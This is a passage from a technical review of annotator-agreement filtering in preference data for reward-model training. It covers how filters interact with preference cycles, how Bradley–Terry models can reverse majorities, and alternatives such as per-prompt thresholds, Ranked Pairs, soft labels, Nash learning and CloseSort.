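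(M − 0.6) / 0.4 ≤ K ≤ (M − 0.6) / 0.2.

K is lowest when all the retained pairs are unanimous and highest when none are. In *TASTE*, the average majority is 74.5% for overall preference among the designers who judged how well images followed the prompt, so a four-of-five rule keeps between 36.3% and 72.5% of those pairs. For the AI-generated images in HPSv2, the average majority is 79%, so the rule keeps between 47.5% and 95% of pairs.

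*TASTE* also gives the exact split over all nine criteria.

| Votes | Share of pairs in *TASTE* | Share if the votes were coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Requiring at least four of five annotators to agree keeps 53.4% of the pairs, and requiring all five keeps 17.3%. If annotators chose by coin flip, 37.5% of pairs would still pass the four-of-five rule, so keeping a third of the data under that rule is not evidence that annotators agree.

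Most of this loss does nothing to prevent cycles. The dataset has 720 prompts with six pairs each, and 84 of the prompts have a cycle. With four responses and a verdict on every pair, all the cycles on a prompt share at least one pair, so removing that pair from each of the 84 prompts would eliminate every cycle while dropping only 84 of the 4,320 pairs. The four-of-five rule drops about 2,013 pairs, or 24 times as many.

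However, counting pairs can overstate the loss. Suppose the annotators are fallible judges of one shared standard, and each picks the better response with the same probability. In a three-to-two vote, two votes on each side cancel out, so the result gives only as much evidence as one annotator's vote. A four-to-one vote gives as much as three votes, and a unanimous vote gives as much as five. By this measure, the three-to-two pairs contain only 19% of the evidence in *TASTE*. But if the annotators have different tastes, a three-to-two vote is useful evidence that opinion is divided, and the filter discards it.

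Losses in other datasets depend on the task and the agreement rule. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science judged each pair of responses by a written criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted, so about one in five of the samples that reached the agreement check failed it. This loss is fairly small, but the annotators' similar backgrounds and the written criterion favoured agreement.

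Disagreement is often more common without such a criterion. Zhang and colleagues found opposite preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A unanimity rule would drop all of these pairs, while a two-thirds threshold would keep MultiPref's three-to-one splits. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. It had about 10,000 pairs, compared with 12,000 in the version that Zhang and colleagues studied, so roughly one pair in six was missing.

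In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared the aesthetic quality of images and were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs, compared with 17.3% in *TASTE*. Annotators in the first study could choose from three answers instead of two, so some of the unanimous results may be ties, which an agreement filter would also drop.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement as a normal step in training a reward model, and suggests three annotators per pair. Two votes out of three is 67%, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. The guide puts the cost of human annotation at $2 to $5 per comparison, so if half fail the filter, each one that remains costs $4 to $10.

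When a prompt has only two responses, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, dropping the pair means losing the prompt. Two responses cannot form a cycle, so the loss is justified only if filtering improves the labels.

### Broken links between responses

The votes on a prompt can place two responses on a common scale only if retained pairs connect them, directly or through other responses. Suppose a filter keeps A over B and C over D and drops the other four pairs. Adding ten points to the scores of both A and B would not change how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, because the model depends only on the difference between the scores in each pair. We therefore can't tell from these votes whether A is better than C.

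There are 64 ways to keep or drop the six pairs among four responses, and 38 of them leave all four connected. If each pair has an independent 50% chance of surviving, the four stay connected 59% of the time. The table extends this calculation to other numbers of responses and to the survival rates in *TASTE*. *TASTE* has four responses per prompt, so the rows for other numbers assume that the same rates would apply.

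| Responses to a prompt | All connected if 50% of pairs survive | If 53.4% survive (four of five) | If 17.3% survive (unanimity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 55% | 8% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 77% | 5% |
| 9 | 96% | 98% | 10% |

When the filter keeps about half the pairs, longer lists of responses are more likely to stay connected, but they need a stricter rule to guarantee that there are no cycles. With five annotators, agreement by four is enough for up to four responses, while five or more responses require unanimity. Adding a fifth response would therefore reduce the share of fully connected prompts from 66% to 5%. Unanimity would also leave 32% of four-response prompts with no pairs, compared with 1% under the four-of-five rule.

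These figures are rough because real votes on different pairs are not independent. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, consistent annotators also prefer A to C, but A and C are already connected through B. However, the pairs that pass the filter may cluster on prompts where one response is clearly better than another, which would leave more prompts fully connected under a strict rule.

Connected responses can still lack a complete order. Suppose A beats both B and C, and the filter drops the comparison between B and C. All three are still connected, but the remaining data do not show whether B or C is better.

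How much this matters depends on how the data is used. A method that estimates a separate score for each response from votes alone cannot compare unconnected responses, but a reward model can, because it is one network trained on many prompts. For example, if annotators preferred short answers on other prompts, the model may give the shorter of two unconnected responses a higher score. This works less well when the filter has dropped nearly all the comparisons on a subject.

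### Points of view that disappear

At a threshold of 64%, if 40% of annotators hold a view and the other 60% oppose it, neither view appears in the retained pairs. If only 30% hold the view, the majority overrules them. The table shows these ranges for several thresholds, assuming everyone takes a side and the panel is large.

| Threshold | Overruled if held by | No verdict if held by | Prevails if held by |
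|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than 50% | exactly 50% | more than 50% |
| 64% | less than 36% | 36% to 64% | more than 64% |
| 75% | less than 25% | 25% to 75% | more than 75% |
| 90% | less than 10% | 10% to 90% | more than 90% |

Raising the threshold keeps more minorities from being overruled, but it also discards more majority preferences. A minority of 40% might prefer no verdict to a defeat, but the reward model does not become neutral just because there is no verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favour one response about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree, even if the models are trained on every annotator's individual choice. They did not test models trained on filtered data, but such a model also has to score each response, and the scores would be equal only by coincidence.

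Minority views can also vanish from the retained pairs. If a dataset records only the winner, a pair in which 70% of annotators chose the winner looks the same as a unanimous one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on MultiPref, when annotators agreed, a model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response a 79% chance of winning, on average, compared with 67% for a model trained on all the individual choices. The majority-label model was also more confident when most annotators had called the pair a tie, at 66% compared with 58%.

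Filtering by agreement drops more pairs on some subjects than others, because people disagree more about some subjects. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other starts to list some. If a filter drops most pairs of this kind, the developer has little human guidance on when the model should refuse, and the model's behaviour will depend on what it has learned from less contentious requests. In *TASTE*, the average majority is 76.7% on whether an image contains the requested text and 72.3% on colour harmony, so a four-of-five filter would probably shift the dataset towards correct text and away from colour.

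In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a different loss, which occurs when developers keep only the most popular response. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to rate responses to prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people. On 23 prompts (21%), at least two responses were acceptable to all three people.

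The 79% mostly reflects how readily the participants accepted responses, which they did 65% of the time. If each person had accepted each response at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval. The participants' written explanations are better evidence that they had good reasons for accepting different responses. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice about corporate life, and two of them also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and the habits of private business.

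An agreement filter might treat such responses better than a rule that picks one winner. If at least two-thirds of people find B acceptable, at most a third can accept A and reject B. If only those people counted as preferring A, the pair would fail any threshold of 50% or more, and neither response would be labelled as worse. But annotators usually have to say which response they prefer, not which ones they would accept. If everyone finds both responses acceptable and 80% slightly prefer A, the pair passes a 75% threshold and B enters the training data as the rejected response.

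### Does filtering improve training?

The best argument for filtering is that it removes errors. Suppose everyone would prefer A to B on reflection, but each annotator picks B by mistake 20% of the time.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 100% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 33% | 0.1% |

Asking five people instead of one removes most of the errors without dropping any pairs. Requiring four of the five to agree, instead of a simple majority, removes about five more wrong labels per 100 pairs, along with about 20 correct ones. That may be worthwhile if data are plentiful and errors are very harmful. Requiring unanimity removes less than one additional error per 100 pairs and drops another 41 pairs.

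Weak preferences are a likely source of such errors. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons in which the participant had called one response much better, because participants who had called one slightly better often changed their minds three days later. For similar reasons, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) kept only high-consensus data when teaching a social chatbot to generate images. Reviewers had to agree both that an image suited that moment of the conversation and that the instructions for generating it reflected what had been said.

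*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) varied the strictness of a filter based mainly on human agreement. Six annotators had labelled each of 5,536 social media posts as sexist or not. The researchers treated the majority's label as the preferred answer and the opposite label as the rejected one, then trained GPT-4o on these pairs. They ranked the pairs by a score that gave 80% of the weight to agreement and 20% to a language model's certainty about the words in the post.

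| Training data | Pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Only posts with a three-to-three split | 665 | 0.653 |
| Highest-ranked 30% | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Highest-ranked 50% | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random 50% | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |

Training on the highest-ranked 30% worked as well as training on everything. This is weak evidence for filtering by agreement, because a random half of the data did about as well as the highest-ranked half. On two smaller models, a random 30% also matched the highest-ranked 30%. The model did worse when trained only on posts that split the annotators evenly, as expected, since their labels are arbitrary. But these posts make up 12% of the full dataset and did no measurable harm there. The test set had only 692 posts, so each F1 score is uncertain by about three points either way, and the experiment could have missed a small effect.

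The test also compares the model's answers with majority labels, so it cannot show whether filtering made the model worse at representing the minority. And judging whether a post is sexist differs from choosing between two chatbot responses. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) is more relevant to whose views survive, because it compares aggregation by consensus with methods that preserve disagreement. Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that handling disagreement differently can change a trained model's behavior.

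Another approach filters annotators instead of pairs. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, simulated 400 chatbot users, each of whom compared 50 pairs of responses. One response in each pair came from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Each user followed a reward model's scores with a probability that varied between users, and otherwise chose at random. Cai and Li estimated how attentive each user was from how often they picked the stronger model's response, then discarded the 20% who seemed least attentive. Across four settings, this raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points.

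The best cut-off kept 80% of users when most were attentive, and fewer when more of them chose at random. When the filter was stricter than that, the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality. The filter made no difference to the win rate when both responses came from the same model, because attentive users then had no stronger model to favour.

All the attentive users in this simulation share one standard of quality, so every disagreement comes from carelessness or chance. The results therefore support removing careless annotators, but cannot show what happens when annotators disagree because their tastes differ. A real user who prefers the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are shorter, would look inattentive and lose all their votes. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of the 227 annotators in MultiPref and found a reliable majority and a sizeable group whose judgments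 it gave less weight. Some of that group may be careless, and others may disagree with the majority. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes scoring annotators on how consistent their own answers are, for example when they see the same pair again. This score would not penalise someone who consistently holds an unpopular view.

Many datasets have only one human label per pair, so developers sometimes use a model's judgment in place of a second opinion. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked public datasets this way and found that, in most types of task, a noticeable share of the labels did not match its reward model's judgments. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label pairs, then trained a larger model on the labels with the highest confidence. With the smaller of its two pairs of models, accuracy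 was 66.7% using all the labels, 67.3% using three-quarters of them, 67.8% using half and 70.0% using 30%. The strictest filter did best, unlike in Cai and Li's simulation. But a model's confidence is not the same as agreement among people, so these percentages can't be used to set a threshold for human votes.

The largest of these projects, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also relied mainly on models to filter its data. It collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million, so discarding a third of them did not leave it short of data. People checked a small part of the data, and their labels guided the language models and reward models that filtered the rest. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement over the starting model, while adding filtered data continued to raise scores.

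In one comparison, careful human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. In another, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while people who also had guidelines for each task, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. These gains came from more accurate judgments, not from requiring more people to agree, so money for extra annotators might sometimes do more good if spent on better checking.

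Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of pairs that had failed the filter and added these pairs to the training data. The average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the discarded pairs were probably mislabelled, and correcting them was more useful than dropping them. The same method would be harmful on questions of taste. If the original label recorded what a minority preferred, reversing it would count those people as supporters of the majority.

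## What does a reward model do with cycles, and what can replace a fixed threshold?

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so a reward model has to contradict at least one majority in it. But removing the cycles does not ensure that the model follows the remaining majorities, because Bradley–Terry training can reverse a majority even without a cycle. Instead of using a fixed threshold, developers can calculate the threshold that each prompt needs, skip only the pairs that would close a cycle, or use a method that keeps every pair.

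### When the right scores exist but training misses them

Liu and colleagues prove that if the majorities contain no cycle and no pair is tied, some set of scores fits them. Without a cycle, some response is unbeaten, and since there are no ties, it beats all the others. It gets the highest score, the response that beats all the remaining ones gets the next highest, and so on. The theorem requires only that the preferred response in each pair has the higher score, so it covers reward models with any formula connecting scores to votes.

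Matching the percentages is harder. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a Bradley–Terry model can fit the votes exactly only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero. The log-odds of A over B are the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. In a cycle, the log-odds are all positive, so they can't add up to zero. Data without a cycle usually fail this test too. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, an exact fit requires 69% to prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the best fit predicts 57% for each of the first two pairs and 63% for A over C.

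The scores in that example are at least in the right order, but a reward model can get the order wrong even without a cycle. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and everyone prefers B to C, so there is no cycle. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all 15 votes gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. It therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

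Halpern and colleagues explain that if each response can have any score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks responses by their Borda score. This is the share of annotators who prefer a response to another one, averaged over the others on the list. Training converges when each response's predicted number of votes equals its actual number. In the example, A has six votes, B has seven and C has two. B ranks above A because every annotator prefers B to C, and without C on the list, A would come first.

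Whether A's Borda score is higher than B's therefore depends on which other responses the developer included. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem with language models, which often produce several versions of the same answer. Adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others.

A short calculation shows how much support protects a pair from reversal. Suppose everyone ranks the same m responses. An annotator who prefers A to B places A at least one position higher, and an annotator who prefers B places it at most m−1 positions higher. If a share s of annotators prefer A, then A is certain to have the higher Borda score when s > (1 − s)(m − 1), which means

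s > (m − 1)/m.

This is the same threshold that rules out cycles when nothing is assumed about the annotators. A pair that passes it would not be reversed even if the developer trained on all the votes without a filter. The calculation assumes that every response can have any score, which is not true of a real reward model.

Filtering helps more when developers train on majority labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. Each pair scored in the wrong order then adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the training penalty. If the retained pairs contain no cycle, the developer can bring the total penalty as close to zero as they like by widening the score gaps in the right direction. Once the total is below log 2, every retained pair is in the right order. For the five annotators above, this gives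 the order A, B, C.

Majority labels are poor training data when they form a cycle. In the medicine example, each response wins one comparison and loses one, so the best fit gives all three the same score. Training on the 57 individual votes instead gives B a score of 0.14, C 0.07 and A −0.21. This order contradicts only the weakest majority, but the gaps between the scores are far too small. The model predicts that 52% prefer B to C and 57% prefer C to A, while the true figures are 68% and 74%.

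### When a reward model overrules everyone

A real reward model's scores cannot be set independently, because the model calculates them all from features of the text with one shared set of weights. A change that improves one comparison can therefore worsen another. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which a score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that Bradley–Terry training can then contradict a majority ranking that the model can represent, and even a unanimous preference. Both failures can happen even if every annotator ranks all the responses and every ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

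In a small constructed example, four responses differ in length and accuracy, both measured relative to response C. Two-thirds of annotators value each extra word at 1 and each accuracy point at 2. The other third value each extra word at −1 and each accuracy point at 0.1.

| Response | Extra words | Extra accuracy points | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
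| A | 200 | 100 | 400 | −190 | 0.87 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 300 | −90 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.001 |

Every annotator prefers D to C, but the fitted model gives C the higher score. Its weights are 0.0033 per word and 0.0021 per accuracy point, so D loses more for being one word shorter than it gains in accuracy. The other five comparisons, which involve differences of around 100 words or more, or 100 points, almost entirely determine these weights. Different weights could have produced the majority's ranking (A, B, D, C).

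Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Disagreement between annotators penalises large score gaps in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Training then uses the available weight where it reduces the penalty most, on comparisons that are frequent or involve large feature differences. A unanimous preference between two similar responses therefore has little influence.

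They also show that more flexible models do not remove the problem. Both failures can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their polynomial example needs more responses as the degree rises, from four for a weighted sum to eight for degree two and 112 for degree ten, so it is weak evidence about how often a large reward model would fail on a list of four to nine responses.

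Changing the comparisons can help a reward model respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training achieves this for a reward model that is a weighted sum of features if the feature differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences, but covering every direction evenly is an idealisation. Even if both conditions hold, the model can contradict a majority ranking.

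Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels recovers the majority ranking whenever there is one and the model can represent it. If the model cannot represent it, any method that uses only majorities can contradict a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that a weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule recovers the majority ranking under the same conditions and never contradicts a unanimous preference, but it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for nearly every response at every position.

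Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured the problem on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which each member of a five-person panel ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. They trained weighted-sum models on samples of 500 panels, using 768 features of each statement. Bradley–Terry training reversed 22.7% of the non-unanimous majority preferences and 2.2% of the unanimous ones.

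Their own method reversed only 1.7% and 0.4%. It first breaks any cycles by ordering the responses from fewest to most majority defeats and dropping the majorities that contradict this order. It then looks for weights that satisfy all the remaining majorities. If there are none, it gives each response a small individual correction. The percentages exclude these corrections because a developer could not apply them to new responses.

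This comparison favours the new method in two ways. It counts contradicted majorities, whereas Bradley–Terry training tries to match the individual votes. It also tests the models on the rankings they were trained on, so the results do not show which would do better on new rankings. But the comparison does show that the features did not force the reversals, since other weights on the same features avoided nearly all of them.

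### The threshold that each prompt needs

Once the votes are in, a developer can calculate the lowest threshold that prevents cycles in them, without needing a general guarantee. For each prompt, the developer adds pairs in descending order of support, adding pairs with equal support together, and stops at the first cycle. The support at that point is the lowest threshold that works, because only pairs with support above the threshold are kept. If no cycle appears before support falls to 50%, a simple majority is enough.

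In the medicine example, C over A is added first, with 14 votes, then B over C, with 13. Adding A over B, with 11 votes, would complete the cycle, so any threshold from 11/19 (57.9%) upwards prevents it. The threshold that guarantees no cycle for any three responses is 66.7%.

Looking at the cycles directly gives the same number. Each cycle disappears once the threshold reaches the level of support for its weakest preference, so the threshold needed is the highest such level among all the cycles on the prompt. This requires no assumption about dimensions or the spread of opinion. It uses only the resulting verdicts, so it also works when different people judged different pairs or when some annotators contradicted themselves. If those verdicts form a unanimous cycle, however, the procedure returns 100% and no preferences remain.

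If annotators' opinions resemble the random models, most prompts need much less agreement to avoid cycles than the threshold that guarantees there are none. In those models, fewer than one in ten three-response prompts had a cycle.

Setting the threshold separately for each prompt keeps more pairs, because a single threshold for the whole dataset has to be strict enough for the worst prompt. In *TASTE*, that means requiring four votes out of five for every prompt. Applying that rule only to the 84 prompts with a cycle would drop at most 504 pairs instead of about 2,013.

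Because the threshold can change, the same level of support can decide between two responses on one prompt but not on another. Adding a response can also raise the threshold and remove an existing verdict between two others. This dependence on other responses is how the procedure avoids the vetoes that Blair and Pollak found, since their theorem applies only to rules that judge each pair solely by the votes on that pair.

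A threshold calculated this way also does not address noise. It keeps three-to-two votes when they do not form a cycle, and another panel might need a different threshold on the same prompt. A developer who wants to remove unreliable labels needs a separate rule.

### Skipping only the pairs that close a cycle

Stopping at the first cycle also discards every weaker pair, including those that create no cycle. Suppose the medicine prompt has a fourth response, D, which ten of the 19 annotators rank last and nine rank first. D loses to each of the others by ten votes to nine. A 57.9% threshold drops all three pairs along with A over B, so no remaining pair compares D with another response.

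Ranked Pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, continues past the first cycle. It goes through the pairs from strongest to weakest and skips a pair only if it would close a cycle with the pairs already accepted. In this example it skips A over B and accepts the other five pairs, which gives the order B, C, A, D.

Ranked Pairs overrules a majority only when a chain of majorities, each at least as strong, runs in the other direction. For example, if 11 annotators prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 14 prefer C to A, Ranked Pairs overrules the majority for A over B. So if annotators are consistent, it never overrules a majority above the general threshold of (m−1)/m.

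Ranked Pairs would drop far less of *TASTE* than a fixed threshold. If every pair has a winner, the majority always prefers each response in the final order to the one just below it. With four responses, the order can therefore contradict the majority on at most three of the six pairs.

| Rule | Pairs dropped in *TASTE*, out of 4,320 |
|---|---|
| Four votes of five on every prompt | about 2,013 |
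| Four votes of five on prompts with a cycle | at most 504 |
| Ranked Pairs | 84 to 252 |
| Fewest possible | 84 |

With only five annotators, though, many pairs on a prompt have the same support. All those split three to two are tied with each other, so the developer's tie-breaking rule can decide which of them Ranked Pairs skips. The method is more convincing with larger panels.

The reward model still learns an order for a skipped pair, here B above A, just as it does for a pair that a threshold drops.

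Markus Schulze's method compares chains of pairwise majorities instead of accepting pairs one at a time. A chain's strength is the number of votes supporting its weakest link, and one response ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. The chain from B to A through C has a strength of 13 votes, while the direct comparison from A to B has only 11. B therefore ranks above A, and the full order is again B, C, A. Schulze's rankings are always transitive. Both methods overrule the weakest majority in a three-response cycle, but they can disagree on longer lists.

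River, a variant by Jobst Heitzig, works like Ranked Pairs but also skips a pair if the losing response has already lost an accepted pair. Each response except the winner then has exactly one accepted defeat, so the accepted pairs form a tree with the winner at its root. On the medicine prompt with four responses, River accepts C over A, B over C and one of the three pairs against D, which is enough to identify B as the winner. But it keeps only m−1 pairs, usually fewer than Ranked Pairs, and may leave some responses unordered relative to each other. It is therefore better suited to choosing one response than to training a reward model on all of them.

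### Training on the votes themselves

The simplest way to keep every pair is to train on support as a soft label. Instead of recording only that A won, the developer records that 58% preferred A, and the penalty for a predicted share p is

−0.58 × log p − 0.42 × log(1 − p).

This is lowest when p is 58%. If each pair has the same number of votes, the result is the same as training on every annotator's vote separately. Training this way pushes the model toward a small gap in scores when the majority is narrow, whereas training on majority labels pushes it toward the largest gap it can produce. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on MultiPref, the model trained on individual choices was less confident than the one trained on majority labels.

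Soft labels need no threshold, and they handle cycles by shrinking the gaps between scores, as with the 57 votes on the medicine prompt. Their main drawback, which the five annotators illustrated, is that a model with free scores follows the Borda ranking, so it can rank the majority's favourite second because of votes involving a third response. Some developers may not mind. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and two of the five annotators ranked the majority's favourite last. The usual criticism is that this rewards blandness.

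### Mixing responses instead of choosing one

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, doesn't use scores. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The language model then plays a game against an opponent, usually a version of itself, and tries to produce the response that people prefer. The goal of training is an equilibrium in which no opponent can expect to win more than half the comparisons.

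For a fixed list of responses, the equilibrium is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. In the medicine example, A leads B by three votes, B leads C by seven and C leads A by nine. The equilibrium gives each response a probability in proportion to the margin between the other two:

- A: 7/19, or 37%
- B: 9/19, or 47%
- C: 3/19, or 16%

Against this mixture, an opponent that always chose A would gain 3 × 9/19 votes against B and lose 9 × 3/19 votes against C, so it would break even. An opponent that always chose B or always chose C would also break even.

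A is more than twice as likely as C, although 14 of 19 annotators prefer C to A. This happens because A beats B, the most common response in the mixture. Varied answers are more welcome when people ask for a poem than when they ask whether they can safely stop taking a medicine. Two people who ask the medical question may get different answers, and one in six will get the response that is careless about risks.

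Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning settles on a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, even if responses below the winner form a cycle. Otherwise it returns a mixture of responses. They regard the mixture as a way to preserve minority preferences, since Condorcet winners become rare in long lists under their random model. But without a cycle there is no mixture, however large the minority. Two of the five annotators above rank A last, yet Nash learning always returns A.

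The strongest theoretical support for Nash learning concerns the average value that annotators get from responses. Suppose each annotator assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness η. The higher η is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value each method achieves. For Nash learning, the ratio is at most about η/2 when η is large, and no method that sees one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee better. For Bradley–Terry training, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and could grow as fast as η².

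These guarantees cover the worst case and assume that the preference model is correct. In practice, the developer also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point, so the mixture depends partly on the answers the model already tended to produce. The main drawbacks are that the answers are random and that training is harder, because the opponent changes as the model learns.

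Stackelberg learning avoids the randomness by having the players move in turn. A leader gives a response, and a follower tries to give one that more people would prefer. Because the follower sees the leader's response first, the leader gains nothing by choosing at random. On the medicine prompt, the leader's best choice is B, which loses to the follower's answer, A, by only 11 votes to 8.

This suits a product that can offer a second attempt when the user dislikes the first. It requires two responses per prompt, and the second does not resolve the cycle, because the follower's response, A, loses to a third response, C, by 14 votes to five.

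### Separating the cycle from the scores

Other models keep ordinary scores and add a second part for cycles. The log-odds that people prefer A to B are then

r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where c(A, B) is the cyclic part and c(B, A) is its negative. In the medicine example, the log-odds around the cycle are 0.32 for A over B, 0.77 for B over C and 1.03 for C over A, a total of 2.12. A least-squares split assigns a third of the total, 0.71, to each step as the cyclic part. What is left fits scores that put B ahead of C by 0.07 and ahead of A by 0.39. On this prompt, the cycle is a bigger part of the votes than any difference in quality.

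A developer can use this split to see how much a single score leaves out. A large cyclic part suggests that the responses are good in different ways, or that the votes are noisy. Huang and colleagues got only a small benchmark gain from adding a cyclic part, which is unsurprising if cycles are uncommon and depend on narrow majorities, because the added part then has little to predict.

The main drawback is that a better description of the cycle still leaves the developer without a rule for choosing a response. Using only the scores gives the order B, C, A, and using the full preferences means returning to Nash learning or a similar game. The cyclic part also depends on two responses at once, so the developer can't find the best of many candidates just by scoring each one.

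### Sorting responses by angle

*Close and Sort*, by Liu, Chen and Yan, introduces CloseSort, which turns cyclic preferences into a single ranking. It looks for the order that makes the observed preferences most likely by maximising the total log-odds in favour of the higher-ranked response in each pair. A strong majority therefore counts for more than a weak one. No fast method is known for this problem in general, but CloseSort solves it quickly if all the log-odds can be reproduced from two numbers per response, the x and y of the model fitted to the Arena-Hard data in the same paper.

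Each response's two numbers define an arrow in a plane. CloseSort adds one more arrow so that they all sum to zero and, laid end to end, form a closed polygon. Liu, Chen and Yan show that the total log-odds of a ranking equals twice the polygon's signed area, which is largest when the arrows are ordered by angle. CloseSort therefore sorts the arrows anticlockwise and reads off the ranking, starting just after the added arrow.

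Two numbers are always enough for three responses. In the medicine example, one valid choice puts A at 90 degrees, B at 180 and C at 293, with the extra arrow at 117. Going anticlockwise from the extra arrow, the order is B, C, A.

Two numbers per system only approximated the Arena-Hard profiles. Liu, Chen and Yan measured how far each method's ranking fell short of the best possible one, as a share of the total log-odds in the profile. On profiles with a cycle, CloseSort's average shortfall was 5.5%, 44% smaller than Borda's 9.9%. The next table gives the difference between CloseSort and each alternative in percentage points. A positive number means CloseSort came closer to the best ranking.

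| Alternative | Profiles with a cycle | Profiles without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Schulze | 4.1 | −1.7 |
| Copeland (most majority wins) | 1.6 | −1.0 |

Copeland and Schulze did better than CloseSort on profiles without a cycle. For those profiles, a ranking that follows every majority is the best possible, so CloseSort's approximation can only match it or do worse. Since about two-thirds of the profiles had no cycle, Copeland was slightly ahead of CloseSort overall. A developer could check for a cycle first and use CloseSort only if there is one.

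The measure also favours methods that, like CloseSort, are designed to maximise total log-odds. Schulze's method is based on the strongest chains of majorities instead, so a lower result does not mean that its rankings are worse in every sense.

The approximation may also filter out noise. In simulations with 14 items, Liu, Chen and Yan drew votes on each pair and compared two rankings with the true preferences. CloseSort's ranking came closer than the ranking that best fit the observed votes in 69% of cases with four votes per pair and in 86% with 64. But the true preferences in these simulations followed the two-number model exactly, which real preferences may not.

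CloseSort needs a comparison of every pair, so a developer cannot use it after an agreement filter has dropped some pairs. Its speed also matters little for a single prompt, because an exact search took 57 microseconds for six items and less than half a second for 18. With four to nine responses, a developer can find the best ranking by exact search, without assuming that two numbers per response are enough.
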